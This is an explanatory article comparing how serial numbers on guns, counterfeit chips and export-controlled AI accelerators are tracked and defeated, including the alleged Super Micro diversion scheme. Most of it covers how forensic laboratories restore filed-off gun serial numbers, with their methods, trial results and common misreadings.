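# Erased gun serial numbers, remarked chips and the relabelling of AI accelerators

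## What a serial number does and the ways it can be defeated

A serial number is a unique code that a manufacturer gives to a single object. Cars, phones, guns and computers all carry them, for warranty claims and recalls as well as policing. Investigators use the number to connect an object to a record that names its buyer. Anyone who diverts goods, meaning that they quietly send them somewhere other than to the buyer on paper, therefore has a reason to erase, replace or move the number. Gun traffickers do this, and sellers of counterfeit electronics do something similar to the markings on chips. In 2026 US prosecutors accused three men of a scheme that included tampering with the serial numbers of servers full of AI chips.

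### A mark, a record and a comparison

Tracking an individual object requires a mark on it, a record of that mark, and someone to compare the two. If any of these is missing, the others are of little use.

A trace follows a serial number through sales records to a holder. For American guns, those records are scattered. Firearms made after 1968 must have a serial number on the metal frame, and makers typically stamp it in, according to RTI International's *Performance Evaluation and Utility Assessment of Magneto-Optical Sensor Technology*, a study of one way to read damaged numbers. When police recover a gun, they send its markings to the National Tracing Center, part of the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF). Staff there use the markings to identify the manufacturer or importer, then follow the gun through wholesaler and retailer to the last known retail purchaser.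 The centre handled nearly 640,000 trace requests in fiscal 2024, according to ATF's *National Tracing Center Fact Sheet* (2025).

Most of the records stay with the companies that made the sales. Some large makers and wholesalers let the centre search their electronic records by serial number, and dealers who close down must send in their books within 30 days. The country has no register of which numbers exist and who holds each gun now. Neil Troppman, a program manager at the centre, told NBC Chicago that no federal database of gun ownership exists. So a trace usually ends at the first retail buyer, and it gives police little more than a lead because that buyer may have parted with the gun years ago.

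The record is again the weak part for AI chips. Avellar and Grunewald (2026) point out in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that inspectors can confirm the right chips are at a site only if they know which chips should be there. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs US export controls, holds licence applications and export filings, but these cover past shipments and don't show which chips are in a given data centre today. BIS's general record-keeping rules don't require inventory logs either, although one category of pre-approved data centre must keep them and report twice a year. Avellar and Grunewald want BIS to build a central registry of chip serial numbers and owners.

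### Class identity and unit identity

Markings can show an object's class identity (its maker, model, grade, production date or lot) or its unit identity (which particular object it is). A gun carries both kinds. The markings that ATF lists as necessary for a trace are the manufacturer, the model if there is one, the calibre or gauge, the importer's name and the serial number. The tracer uses the class markings to find the right company and the serial number to find the gun's entry in that company's records.

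The markings on an ordinary chip usually identify its class, not the individual chip. The maker prints a part number and a date or lot code on the package around the die, the small piece of silicon that is the working part. Every chip from one lot can bear the same text, so a swap between two of them would be undetectable from the outside, though for most purposes it wouldn't matter.

Engineers have proposed ways to identify individual ordinary chips. *Towards the Avoidance of Counterfeit Memory* (2019) lists several anti-counterfeiting schemes, including an electronic chip ID, a unique number stored in permanent memory on the chip. The US military research agency DARPA proposed the "dielet", a tiny add-on with an encryption engine and tamper sensors that a maker could attach to a component. In *Combating Counterfeit Components in the DoD Supply Chain*, Wagner (2019) judged that dielets would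 need to be cheap, and that all major manufacturers would have to adopt them before they were fully effective.

An AI server carries both kinds of identity in several places. The shipping box has a label and a serial-number sticker, the server has its own, and the AI chips inside have device serial numbers and a model name. Each modern AI chip also contains a unique secret key, which it can use to produce an attestation, a signed answer to a challenge that only the holder of that key could give. These identifiers can be separated, because stickers peel off and components can be removed from the server, but the key stays in the chip.

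### AI accelerators and why governments want to count them

An AI accelerator is a processor, usually a graphics processing unit (GPU), built for training and running AI models. Examples include Nvidia's H100 and H200 and AMD's MI325X. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dates the original US controls on advanced computing chips to October 7, 2022. The agency has widened them since, "albeit in fits and starts", according to Morrison Foerster's law firm alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) warns that models trained and run on such hardware can be used for purposes including more effective weapons of mass destruction, better conventional weapons, cyber-espionage and disinformation.

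The restriction on China is a licence requirement that is stricter for more powerful chips. Since January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has reviewed applications for the H200 and similar or weaker chips case by case, under conditions set out in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). It presumes denial for anything more powerful. One condition is that an independent US laboratory confirms the chips' performance before each shipment leaves, though it may test only a representative sample. This checks the chips' class identity, so it can establish that they are no faster than the exporter declared, but it can't show where any one of them ends up. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 addresses onward movement more directly by requiring licences for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a raised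 risk of diversion. Companies with US headquarters or a US parent are exempt if they meet reporting requirements.

People who propose international agreements to limit the most advanced AI also want to count accelerators, because large numbers of them are the ingredient that such an agreement could most plausibly control. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals and found a chip location registry in seven. The most concrete text is the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Within 120 days of the treaty's entry into force, each party would file a register of every chip cluster with more capacity than 16 H100s, giving location, type, quantity and, where available, serial numbers, and update it at least every 90 days. The draft covers existing chips as well as new ones on the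 grounds that the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips. Its text concedes that the political will for such a treaty doesn't exist yet.

Serial numbers help inspectors detect an owner who shows the same thousand chips at two sites on different days, which a simple headcount would miss. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) suggests that inspectors catalogue the identifiers they find and match them to the declared inventory. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) likens a registry that follows each chip from fabrication to destruction to the accounting that governments already do for nuclear material. However, the ownership of existing chips is only partly known. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, of which the research group Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million to an owning company. Some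 of the rest belong to known smaller firms or to owners in China, but hundreds of thousands to millions have no known owner. *The Closing Window* (2026) adds that tracking chips gets harder with delay, because sales to many small buyers spread them out.

### Five ways to defeat the number

Any tampering with a serial number leaves an inspector with no number, a wrong number, or a correct number on the wrong object. The last is by far the hardest to notice.

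**Obliteration** is removing or damaging a serial number so that nobody can read it. The standard example is a gun whose owner has filed or ground the number off the frame. This breaks the trace, but the lack of a number on a modern American gun is itself evidence that somebody removed one. A laboratory can sometimes make the number readable again, which is called restoration.

**False marking** puts untrue information on the object. On chips this is usually called remarking, and it sometimes follows blacktopping, a coating that hides the old text. Wagner shows a component whose package identified it as an operational amplifier, a common signal-amplifying circuit, but whose die was marked as a different manufacturer's voltage reference, a part with a different function. A false mark tends to conflict with other evidence, such as the die, the shape of the package or the maker's records. For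 example, altering one digit of a gun's serial number may produce a number that the factory never used or that it put on a different model.

**Label transfer** moves a genuine label from one object to another. Avellar and Grunewald describe someone stripping the identifier from one chip and fixing it to a second so that the second appears compliant. Because the number is real and in the record, comparing the two reveals nothing wrong. An export inspector has to look for damage around the label or for another identifier that didn't move with it.

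A **cloned identity** is one unit identity on two or more objects. Suppose two working accelerators carry the same serial number in two data centres, and a different inspector visits each. Both visits go well. The duplicate comes to light only if both sightings reach the same register, which is a fair argument for having a single register in the first place. The example is hypothetical; the nearest thing in Avellar and Grunewald is a warning that an owner might hand over a replica bearing the right identifiers in place of the genuine chip. (In the literature on counterfeit electronics a "cloned" chip is something else, a copy of a chip's design. *A Non-invasive Technique to Detect Authentic/Counterfeit SRAM Chips* (2021) uses the word that way.)

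**Substitution of a dummy** replaces the object and keeps the number. Prosecutors alleged in the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026) that three men linked to the server maker Super Micro Computer had staged thousands of non-working replica servers for inspections in Southeast Asia after the real machines had gone to China. One of them, the broker Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty in October to four counts, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). The company's co-founder, Wally Liaw, denies the charges, according to Constantin's *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026). An inspector who only reads the stickers can miss a dummy, but asking for it to be switched on would expose it.

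Real schemes mix these methods. The Super Micro dummies needed labels and serial-number stickers, so the alleged plan involved relabelling as well as substitution. Prosecutors say the defendants and their partners also falsified the record, which none of the five methods involves, by writing documents that named a Southeast Asian company as the end user of the servers. If so, the paperwork for the diverted machines named the wrong holder from the day of sale, even if its serial numbers were accurate.

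### Where the comparison stops

People tamper with the marks on guns, counterfeit chips and smuggled accelerators for different purposes. Chip counterfeiters mostly want a better price. *Silicon Dating* (2020), which proposes a way to tell a chip's age, describes brokers who widen their margins by passing off inferior devices as the original maker's quality. According to the paper, 80 to 90% of the counterfeits on the market are really old chips that somebody took off used boards and sold as new. Counterfeiters lie about a chip's class identity, such as whether it is new, what grade it is or who made it, and neither buyer nor seller cares which individual chip it is.

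A gun trafficker and a chip diverter both need to break the link between a particular unit and the buyer on record. The trafficker has no need to lie about the gun itself, and the diverter's customer in China wants a real accelerator and presumably gets one.

People who hide a gun's origin and people who divert accelerators defeat serial numbers differently because the checks run in opposite directions. To trace a gun, police start with the weapon they already have and work back to a record, so erasing the number is enough to stop the trace. Export inspectors start with the record and look for the accelerator it lists. An accelerator with its number filed off would fail the inspection immediately, just as a missing one would, so the diverter has to make the expected number appear in the expected place.

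This limits how much the electronics industry's detection methods can contribute. They were developed to check whether a part is what its markings say it is. They would expose a dummy server at once, but not a genuine accelerator carrying the label of another genuine accelerator of the same model, because the label would still describe the type of part correctly.

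## How a filed-off gun serial number is recovered

Someone who files the serial number off a gun usually stops when the characters disappear. The metal underneath often still carries damage from the original stamping, in the shape of the number, and a forensic laboratory can make that damage visible. Nearly every restoration method relies on this damage, so an examiner's chances of recovering the number depend a good deal on how the manufacturer applied it.

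### What a stamp does to the metal

To stamp a number, a manufacturer drives a steel punch into the frame. Metals consist of small crystals, called grains, in which the atoms sit in regular rows. Light pressure bends the rows, and they spring back when it stops. A punch presses much harder, so the rows slip over one another and stay displaced. This permanent change, called plastic deformation, spreads into the metal below and beside the hollow left by the punch. Fortini, Merlin and colleagues write in *Using the Etching Technique to Restore Stamped Marks* that how far it spreads depends on the material, the force and the shape of the punch. They would prefer manufacturers to use blunt punches, which generally deform the metal to a greater depth than sharp ones.

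Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Modulating Reaction Kinetics Using an Electrolytic Method*, examined this damage in steel plates used as stand-ins for the stamped identification numbers of cars. Under the microscope, the grains below a stamped character were stretched, and they stayed stretched after polishing had removed the hollow. The direction of the crystal rows changed between neighbouring spots by an average of 1.56 degrees in deformed steel and 0.33 degrees in undeformed steel.

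Stamping can damage the metal below the mark. White and Keller, in *Firearm Serial Number Restoration with Electron Backscatter Diffraction*, detected damage about 0.52 mm below the bottom of a stamped imprint about 0.24 mm deep.

### Marking rules and marking methods

In the US, ATF's *Identification of firearms and armor piercing ammunition* requires licensed manufacturers and importers to mark the serial number at least 0.003 inches deep, in characters at least 1/16 inch (1.6 mm) high. That depth is about 0.08 mm, a little less than the thickness of office paper. It is measured from the flat surface of the metal, not from the top of the ridge that a punch raises around its hollow.

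The rule names engraving, casting and stamping, and allows other methods if the mark can't readily be obliterated, altered or removed. It sets no requirement for how the metal under the mark is deformed, so two guns can both comply yet have very different amounts of deformed metal from which a laboratory could recover a filed-off number.

Dot peening builds each character from many small strikes of a stylus, which press the metal and leave plastic deformation just as stamping does. A laser vaporises the metal. The Forensic Technology Center of Excellence's *Validation and Evaluation of Magneto-Optical Imaging Technology for Recovering Obliterated Serial Numbers* (2015), a test of one imaging method on real guns, describes what remains as a heat-affected zone that holds little information. Mechanical engraving is somewhere in between, because the tool cuts metal away but also strains the metal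 around the groove. Oxford Instruments polished away an engraved number and then read it with an electron microscope, as described in its *Forensic Reconstruction of Removed Serial Numbers with EBSD*. *Potential Application of EBSD to Serial Number Restoration* reports that ordinary chemical etching has a much lower success rate on engraved and laser-etched numbers than on stamped ones.

Studies disagree on whether erased laser marks can be recovered. *An assessment of a non-destructive magneto-optical imaging technique* (Henwood, Helliker and colleagues, 2023) reports recovering every stamped character in its trial but no laser-engraved ones. *Shedding a Light on Firearms Marking* (Arancibia, Boyce and de Pedro, 2024), a working paper for a United Nations disarmament centre, reports that laser marks deeper than 0.2 mm could be restored to some extent on stainless steel, mild steel and aluminium.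 That trial used a small sample and only two models of laser machine. Depth may explain part of the difference between the results, but probably not all of it. Henwood and colleagues ground away 0.24 mm on average to remove their laser marks, so some of those marks may have been about as deep as the ones restored in the UN trial.

A laser mark at the US minimum depth is less than half as deep as the marks for which the UN paper reports partial success. The International Tracing Instrument, which UN member states adopted in 2005, calls for markings that are recoverable "as far as technically possible". Henwood and colleagues conclude that manufacturers should avoid lasers for unique identifying marks. They also advise examiners not to try the usual steel etchant on a laser mark, because it would damage the evidence and would probably not recover the number.

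### Before anyone touches the metal

The Organization of Scientific Area Committees for Forensic Science (OSAC) drafts standards for US forensic laboratories. Its *Test Method for the Restoration of Obliterated Serial Numbers and Other Markings* (2024) is a proposed standard that describes the whole examination step by step. State laboratory manuals follow a similar sequence, such as Maine's *Serial Number Restoration Methods* (2025) and the North Carolina State Crime Laboratory's *Technical Procedure for Serial Number Restoration* (2021).

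Restoration comes late in the examination because it changes the gun. Examiners first make sure the gun is unloaded, and they normally test-fire it before working on the number. In North Carolina, an examiner who expects to use acid must first check whether the gun works, even if the police didn't ask for that. Colleagues collecting fingerprints or biological traces also have to finish before restoration begins.

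The examiner then photographs the damaged area and records its position, any coating, any surviving fragments of characters and the likely method of removal. The examiner also tests the metal with a magnet, because whether it is magnetic largely determines the next steps, and looks up how the manufacturer wrote its serial numbers. ATF publishes a guide to the structure of serial numbers, and many laboratories keep reference guns for checking typeface and spacing.

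The scratches left by a file or grinder may also be evidence, because an examiner could later match them to a tool in a suspect's possession. Polishing would remove them, so if they matter to the case, the examiner first makes a cast of the surface.

The examiner next looks for another copy of the number, which could make restoration unnecessary. Some manufacturers etch a duplicate on an internal surface, too small to read without magnification. Others embed one inside a polymer frame, and the examiner has to cut or melt the plastic to reach it. Guns may also carry a barcode. In Code 39, a common format, each character consists of five bars and four spaces, each either wide or narrow. Every bar keeps the same width along its whole length, so a surviving strip across the code can be enough to read it. If a scanner fails, Maine's examiners enlarge a photograph, label each bar and space as wide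 or narrow, and look up the pattern in a table.

### Cleaning, polishing and the choice of method

Sometimes the number is still there but covered. Fortini and colleagues describe cases in which grinding debris has packed into the remains of the characters, so the surface looks blank until somebody cleans it. X-ray imaging has revealed numbers under paint, body filler or weld metal.

If cleaning isn't enough, the examiner polishes the area with a fine abrasive, because scratches from a file can hide a faint character or make false lines in the image. Polishing also removes metal, and the remaining deformed layer may be shallow. OSAC therefore advises smoothing the surface as far as possible without destroying that layer, and accepts that an examiner may have to leave some deep scratches. Fortini and colleagues cite several researchers who insist on a mirror finish and others who skipped polishing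 because the deformed zone was thin.

The choice of restoration method depends on the material of the frame and on how much change to the evidence the examiner can accept.

| Method | Suitable material | Effect on the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Magnetic particle inspection | Magnetic steels | None apart from any polishing; repeatable |
| Magneto-optical imaging | Steels, where the sensor can touch the surface | None apart from any polishing; repeatable |
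| Chemical etching | Steel, aluminium and zinc alloys | Dissolves metal and can destroy the remaining trace |
| Electrochemical etching | Mainly steel | Dissolves metal, usually faster |
| Heating | Polymer | Softens the surface and may melt it |
| Electron backscatter diffraction | Demonstrated on stainless steel | Needs a fine polish and sometimes a light etch |

OSAC recommends using non-destructive methods, where they suit the material, before destructive ones. Its text covers only the most common techniques, so it omits magneto-optical imaging and electron backscatter diffraction.

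### Magnetic particles

Magnetic particle inspection began as an industrial test for cracks in steel. The examiner places the poles of a magnet on either side of the missing number and covers the area with a liquid containing fine magnetic particles. The magnetic field runs mostly inside the steel, but the deformed steel under the old characters carries it less easily, so a little of the field leaks out of the surface above them. The particles collect where it leaks and form a rough outline of the number.

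Deformed metal leaks much less magnetic field than a crack does, so technique matters more in recovering serial numbers than in the industrial test for cracks. In *Magnetic Particle Recovery of Serial Numbers*, Utrata and Johnson (2003) stamped digits into blocks of one alloy steel, then machined the digits off so that the remaining deformation lay at different distances below the lost marks. They compared ways of magnetising the blocks and making the digits visible. Direct current in the magnetising coil gave the best images, while alternating current gave almost nothing. Fluorescent particles under ultraviolet light were much easier to read than non-fluorescent ones. Dry powder revealed no digits, even on their best block.

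The steel's heat treatment made a large difference. Utrata and Johnson heat-treated the blocks in different ways, and the ones they quenched and then tempered (cooled quickly, then gently reheated) showed the most digits. Two guns of the same alloy may therefore respond differently, and the researchers had no reliable way to tell in advance which guns the method would work on. They also could not fully explain why crime laboratories sometimes succeeded with dry powder and small hand-held magnets, though they suspected that little metal had been removed in those cases.

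Even so, they advised trying magnetic particles before acid, and both state manuals now specify that order. A failed attempt takes a few minutes and doesn't alter the deformed metal. The examiner can also repeat the method later, for instance after more polishing or a first round of etching.

### Magneto-optical imaging

A magneto-optical sensor makes the same leaking field visible without any liquid. It is a thin wafer with a layer of magnetic garnet and a mirror behind it. The examiner lays the wafer on the gun, holds a magnet nearby and shines polarised light, which vibrates in a single direction, through the garnet. The mirror reflects the light back through the garnet. As the light passes through, the magnetic field slightly rotates its direction of vibration (the Faraday effect). A polarising filter then turns differences in rotation into light and dark, producing a live picture of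 the field. The number is visible in this picture if enough deformation remains.

RTI International's first report on the method covered tests on flat metal samples, because the sensor's rigid box couldn't reach the curved parts of a gun. In the second phase, examiners at the Johnson County crime laboratory in Kansas took the sensor out of the box and laid it directly on firearms. One of them, Jason Butell, found that broken pieces of sensor worked as long as they covered the number. These pieces cost less than $1,000, compared with about $15,000 for the original viewing system, according to Dawson's *Magneto-Optical Sensors Bring Obliterated Serial Numbers Back to Life* (2015).

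The Kansas trial used 67 guns with known numbers. Before removing each number, the examiners checked that the sensor could detect it, reasonably assuming that a sensor that missed an intact number would also miss a removed one. They then tried magnetic particles on the same guns. The project's leader, Rudi Luyendijk, had told Dawson that the sensor was more sensitive than any current method, but in the final results on real guns, the two methods recovered about the same share of numbers. The sensor's main practical advantages were that it usually needed less polishing and made less mess.

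Neither magnetic method helps with an aluminium or zinc frame.

### Chemical etching

Etching is the oldest of the common methods and still the most widely used on metal. The examiner wipes the area with a swab dipped in a corrosive solution, which dissolves the deformed metal faster than the metal around it. Atoms in a distorted crystal have more stored energy than atoms in an orderly one, so they leave the surface more readily. The deformed and undeformed areas also have slightly different corrosion potentials, so in the solution they behave a little like the two ends of a battery, and the deformed area corrodes first. The difference in corrosion changes how the surface reflects light, and the old character appears faintly.

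Different metals need different solutions. For steel, OSAC lists three mixtures of copper chloride and hydrochloric acid, called Davis, Turner's and Fry's reagents, from mildest to strongest. The options for aluminium and zinc include ferric chloride and nitric acid. Examiners test a solution on a spot away from the number and don't use it unless it reacts properly. North Carolina's manual describes the ideal reaction as a slow darkening with no bubbles.

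Etching slowly matters because the acid also attacks the surrounding metal. Etching for too long removes the deformed layer and the contrast with it. Fortini and colleagues saw characters appear and then fade almost at once. OSAC therefore has examiners record each character as it appears instead of waiting for the complete number. Afterwards they rinse the surface with water and coat it with something like oil or lacquer to prevent rust. *Serial Number Restoration*, a student research poster from Boise State University, notes that nobody can repeat the test on the same evidence, because etching destroys what is left of the number. A defence expert who doubts the reading may have only the photographs to examine.

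Fortini and colleagues compared five etching solutions on the kind of steel gunmakers use. They stamped seven characters into each of fifty discs, measured the depth of the marks and then honed the surface down in steps. Fry's reagent could still bring characters back after the surface was honed to 0.06 mm below the marks. They tested no deeper removal, so this isn't a measured limit of the method. A nitric acid solution recovered the most characters overall.

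An electric current can speed up the etching. The examiner connects the gun to the positive terminal of a low-voltage supply and the soaked swab to the negative one, which drives metal into the solution. The reaction is hard to control, so Wang and colleagues tried adding a corrosion inhibitor, a chemical that sticks to the metal and slows the acid down. The inhibitor reduced corrosion everywhere, but it also increased the electrical difference between deformed and undeformed steel, to a maximum of 6 millivolts. With the right dose, characters ground off steel plates became readable in three to four minutes. Too little inhibitor left the steel poorly protected, and too much weakened the etching and overheated the plate. The experiment used a single grade of carbon steel, so the result is promising for car numbers but only suggestive for guns.

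### Polymer frames

Many modern pistols have polymer frames. Some of these have a stamped metal plate set into the plastic, as the Sacramento County District Attorney's *Serial Number Restoration* notes, and the examiner can treat the plate like any other piece of metal. Federal rules also allow such a plate when a licensed dealer has to put a number on a privately made gun.

When the characters are in the plastic itself, examiners usually try heat. Stamping makes plastic less resistant to heat where it deforms it, so careful warming with a lamp or heat gun may make the characters reappear as the surface starts to soften. It is difficult to stop before the surrounding plastic melts. Maine's laboratory also applies a solvent, ethyl acetate, before heating.

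Gentler methods are at an earlier stage of development. RTI International was surprised to find that chemical etching might work on a type of nylon. According to Lab Manager's *A New Advanced Forensics Tool*, researchers detected stamping damage in polymer with Raman spectroscopy, which identifies changes in a material from the way it scatters laser light. The technique needs no chemicals or heat and leaves the sample intact.

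### Reading the crystal directly

Electron backscatter diffraction uses an electron microscope to map distortion in the metal's crystal structure. The microscope aims a narrow beam at one point on the surface, and the electrons that bounce back form a pattern of bands on a detector. The pattern is sharp where the rows of atoms are regular and blurred where they are distorted. The beam scans the surface point by point, and software plots the sharpness of the pattern at each one. The deformed metal under the old stamp shows up as a shape on the map.

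White and Keller, of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, tested this on a letter X that they had stamped into stainless steel and polished away. A simpler type of electron image showed a faint outline that was hard to recognise without knowing what to look for. The diffraction map showed a clear X, but scanning a single character could take up to nine hours. The researchers discarded most of their data points to mimic a coarser scan, which they estimated would take about 5.4 minutes per character, or less than an hour for an eight-character number.

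That was one letter in one kind of steel, and White and Keller hadn't yet compared the technique with etching. The gun part would also have to fit inside the microscope. The technique looks most useful for important cases in which other methods have failed.

### When there is nothing left to read

Restoration fails if the removal went deeper than the metal deformed by stamping. The remaining metal was not deformed when the number was stamped, so no reagent, magnet or microscope can reveal it. The depth of the deformed zone varies from gun to gun. Fortini and colleagues cite earlier work showing that a deeper stamp leaves a number recoverable to a greater depth, which is a good argument for marking guns much deeper than the law requires.

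Later damage can also hide a number if it covers the same patch of metal, because these methods detect distorted metal whatever caused the distortion. The image then shows the later damage, as the Kansas examiners found on several test guns.

An examiner can't tell from a failed attempt which of these things happened. The cause could equally be a laser mark that left little deformation, or a solution that didn't suit the alloy. Maine's manual warns that a blank surface doesn't prove there was never a number, and that an obliterated number doesn't prove somebody destroyed it on purpose. Some guns made before the 1968 law never had a number.

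### From a faint image to a number

Many restorations recover only part of the number. OSAC wants the report to show every position in the number, including those the examiner couldn't read. North Carolina's manual gives the example "1234*6", where the asterisk stands for a character that is most likely a 5 but might be a 6. This is still useful for a trace, because two candidate numbers lead to at most two entries in a manufacturer's records, and the examiner can rule one out if it belongs to a different model. Maine's examiners consult the manufacturer, ATF's tracing centre and the structure guide to exclude characters in this way.

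The same knowledge can bias the reading, because someone who expects a 5 may see one in a vague smudge. Fortini and colleagues noticed that in most experiments the person who stamps the characters also reads the restored ones. They showed their images in random order to thirty observers, who didn't know whether each surface had been etched yet. The Kansas project was weaker on this point, because its team developed Photoshop steps for sharpening partly recovered numbers on an image whose correct characters they had already written down. Steps adjusted until the right answer appears may work less well on a gun whose number nobody knows.

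Software that reads the characters could reduce this problem. Gurung (2020), in *Feature Extraction and Pattern Recognition with Fusion Classification in Infrared Thermal Imaging*, combined pattern recognition with a heat camera to try to limit human error. Heat moves slightly differently through deformed metal, so the surface above an old stamp warms or cools at a different rate from the metal around it. Software can compare the resulting shape with a library of known characters. The Boise State students tried a related technique on practice pieces from a forensic supplier, which they painted orange or black to help the surface absorb heat.

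In the two state laboratories, people still decide which characters to report. Maine's July 2025 procedure lets examiners adjust the contrast and levels of a photograph in Photoshop or a similar program, but a second examiner must verify every character before the laboratory reports it.

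## How often recovery works, and how many guns turn up with erased numbers

In the first three months of 1974, the Chicago police laboratory tried to restore the numbers on 124 guns and succeeded with 75, about 60%. Treptow (1977), in *Methods for the Restoration of Obliterated Serial Numbers*, reports that the laboratory succeeded somewhat more often with steel frames (63%) than with aluminium and zinc ones (54%). Its examiners counted a restoration as a success if they could read the whole number, or enough of it to show that it matched a hidden copy elsewhere on the gun, so the 60% may include some partial readings. The figure predates the spread of laser marking and polymer frames, so a laboratory today could do noticeably better or worse.

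Recovered numbers often gave the police no lead. The Chicago laboratory checked all 75 against a national list of stolen guns and found 10 matches. Only four of the guns were registered with the city. Treptow thought restoration would be much more useful to the police if registration laws covered more guns. Neither check was a trace through sales records, which can succeed even when a gun was never stolen or registered.

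Other casework figures cover single methods and are much lower. In 2003, when the usual tools were dry powder and a hand-held magnet, Utrata and Johnson put crime laboratories' success rate with magnetic particles at "10% or so". Germany's federal criminal police have used a magneto-optical sensor since 2009, generally as the first method they try on a steel gun. Bert Weimar, who works there, told the Forensic Technology Center of Excellence that it was the only method they needed in 10% of cases. Both figures are consistent with the Chicago one because an examiner who fails with one method usually tries another.

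### Trials on test pieces

In 1973 Stanley Young, an engineer at NASA, announced that water agitated by ultrasound could etch metal and bring back an erased number. NASA hired Chicago State University to evaluate the technique. Treptow's group found that nobody had compared restoration methods under controlled conditions, so they decided to test all of them.

His students stamped numbers into samples of eight metals, ground the surface down in steps and recorded how much of the number each method could recover at each step. Treptow divided the thickness of metal removed by the depth of the stamp, and scored each method by the ratio at which it still recovered half of the number. A score of 1 means that the method can recover half of the number down to about the bottom of the original stamp, and a score of 3 means that it can do so down to three times that depth.

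On alloy steel, magnetic particles scored 1.15, ultrasound 1.40, nitric acid 2.15 and Fry's reagent 3.00. Turner's reagent with an electric current scored highest, at 3.10. Repeat experiments agreed to within 10%. Turner's reagent with current also had the highest score in the study, 5.90 on stainless steel, while no method scored above 2.40 on aluminium. Rankings changed a lot from metal to metal. Magnetic particles, the weakest of those five methods on alloy steel, scored 4.25 on tool steel and beat every etching solution. Young's ultrasonic technique didn't come first on any of the eight metals.

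These results are encouraging, but the test pieces were flat samples of known metal, and the students controlled the stamping and the grinding. Treptow therefore repeated some of the tests on real gun frames from Colt, whose numbers had been ground only until they were no longer visible.

Several etching solutions recovered the whole number from the steel frames. Magnetic particles recovered about half of the number on one type of steel frame and none of it on the other. Numbers on the aluminium revolver frames were much harder to recover. Seven of the nine methods tried on them recovered nothing, including the one that had scored best on the aluminium test pieces in the first round. The frames contained 4.4% copper, whereas the test pieces had very little of any added metal, and the solutions reacted differently.

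### Trials on real guns

After testing steel blocks, Utrata and Johnson also tried the method on only six guns, four of carbon or alloy steel and two of magnetic stainless steel. They ground off the markings on the first four, tried to recover them, polished the surface more finely and tried again. The two stainless guns came from the Iowa state crime laboratory with their numbers already gone. Most of the six responded well, and they concluded that most steel guns were good candidates for the method. They presented the results as photographs of individual guns and calculated no success rate, so the trial can't be compared directly with the 10% from casework. It does suggest that poor technique explained part of that low figure. The numbers on guns that reached crime laboratories may also have been harder to recover.

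The Kansas trial of the magneto-optical sensor was larger. The examiners first tested the sensor on bars of three steels. On all three, it showed all six characters after 0.015 inches (0.38 mm) of metal had been removed below the stamp, five times the minimum depth of a serial number under US rules. The sensor was far less successful on guns from which only enough metal had been removed to make the number disappear.

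| How the maker applied the number | Guns | Whole number recovered | Part recovered | Nothing legible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stamping | 20 | 9 (45%) | 3 | 8 |
| Dot peening | 21 | 13 (62%) | 1 | 7 |
| Laser | 20 | 7 (35%) | 3 | 10 |

Magnetic particles gave almost the same results on the same guns: 40% full recovery for stamped numbers, 75% for dot-peened and 35% for laser-etched. (The four outcomes the Center lists for dot-peened guns under this method add up to 104%, so the 75% is probably slightly wrong.) The other six of the 67 guns had a different kind of damage and yielded no numbers.

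Differences in the steel and in how hard each maker struck the stamp are more likely than curved surfaces to explain the gap between bars and guns. The project team chose its guns from a reference collection and had no control over the steel or the stamping. Curved surfaces don't seem to be the cause, because the sensor recovered at least part of every stamped number on a barrel or silencer.

Surprisingly, the Kansas examiners fully recovered seven of 20 laser-etched numbers, whereas Henwood and colleagues recovered none in their later trial. The Kansas examiners stopped removing metal once the number was illegible. Henwood and colleagues may have removed metal to a greater depth below the marks, but the published figures are not enough to tell. The Kansas team had also seen each number before removing it, which could have helped them read it afterwards.

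Reading the samples is itself a source of error. In the first phase of the project, two examiners looked at the same samples with the same sensor. Their agreement scored 0.44, which the Center calls moderate, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

In a real case, an examiner can also combine methods, while these trials normally score one at a time. Treptow got his clearest results on the aluminium revolver frames by heating them until the number appeared and then etching them with acid. An examiner may also have a hidden copy of the number to compare. But the examiner doesn't know how deep the stamp was or how much metal is missing, and often has to guess the alloy.

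### Which characters people misread

In *Misidentifications of Alphanumeric Characters in Serial Number Restorations*, Waszczuk, Peacock and colleagues studied how characters are misread in restored serial numbers. They first collected the published results of 16 proficiency tests run by Collaborative Testing Services from 2014 to 2021. For each test, the company sends laboratories a metal bar with an erased six-character number, which each participant restores and reports. About 240 people took part in each round.

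Participants misread the letter N in 11.8% of cases, most often as an H, and the letter B in 6.4%, usually as an 8. They misread each of the other characters less than 1.5% of the time, and each digit less than 1%. Results varied widely between rounds. In one, every participant got all six characters right, including an N, while in another only 60.4% identified the N. The researchers suspect that the stamping or the grinding was deeper in some rounds than in others, but the company doesn't publish those measurements.

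Different laboratories can make the same mistake. In one round, the number was K1J9D6. The company had three laboratories check the bars before sending them out, and one read the D as a zero. The company sent them out anyway, and 18 of the 296 participants made the same mistake.

The tests use only some of the alphabet, so the researchers ran their own exercise with every letter. They stamped random six-character numbers into 64 steel plates, ground them off and restored them by etching. Thirty-nine people, 18 of them with some training in restoration, then read the plates, usually five people to a plate. That gave 1,932 readings of single characters. The table compares the two sets of results for the ten characters that people misread most often in the exercise, and for N and D.

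| Character | Misread in proficiency tests | Misread in plate exercise | Common misreading |
|---|---|---|---|
| G | Not used | 62% | C |
| Q | Not used | 50% | 0 |
| S | Not used | 50% | 8 |
| I | Not used | 41% | F or T |
| C | 0.8% | 36% | 0 or 6 |
| R | Not used | 33% | 8 |
| W | Not used | 25% | Y, 2, K or O |
| 0 | 0.3% | 21% | G |
| J | 1.4% | 21% | 3 or 0 |
| B | 6.4% | 19% | 8 |
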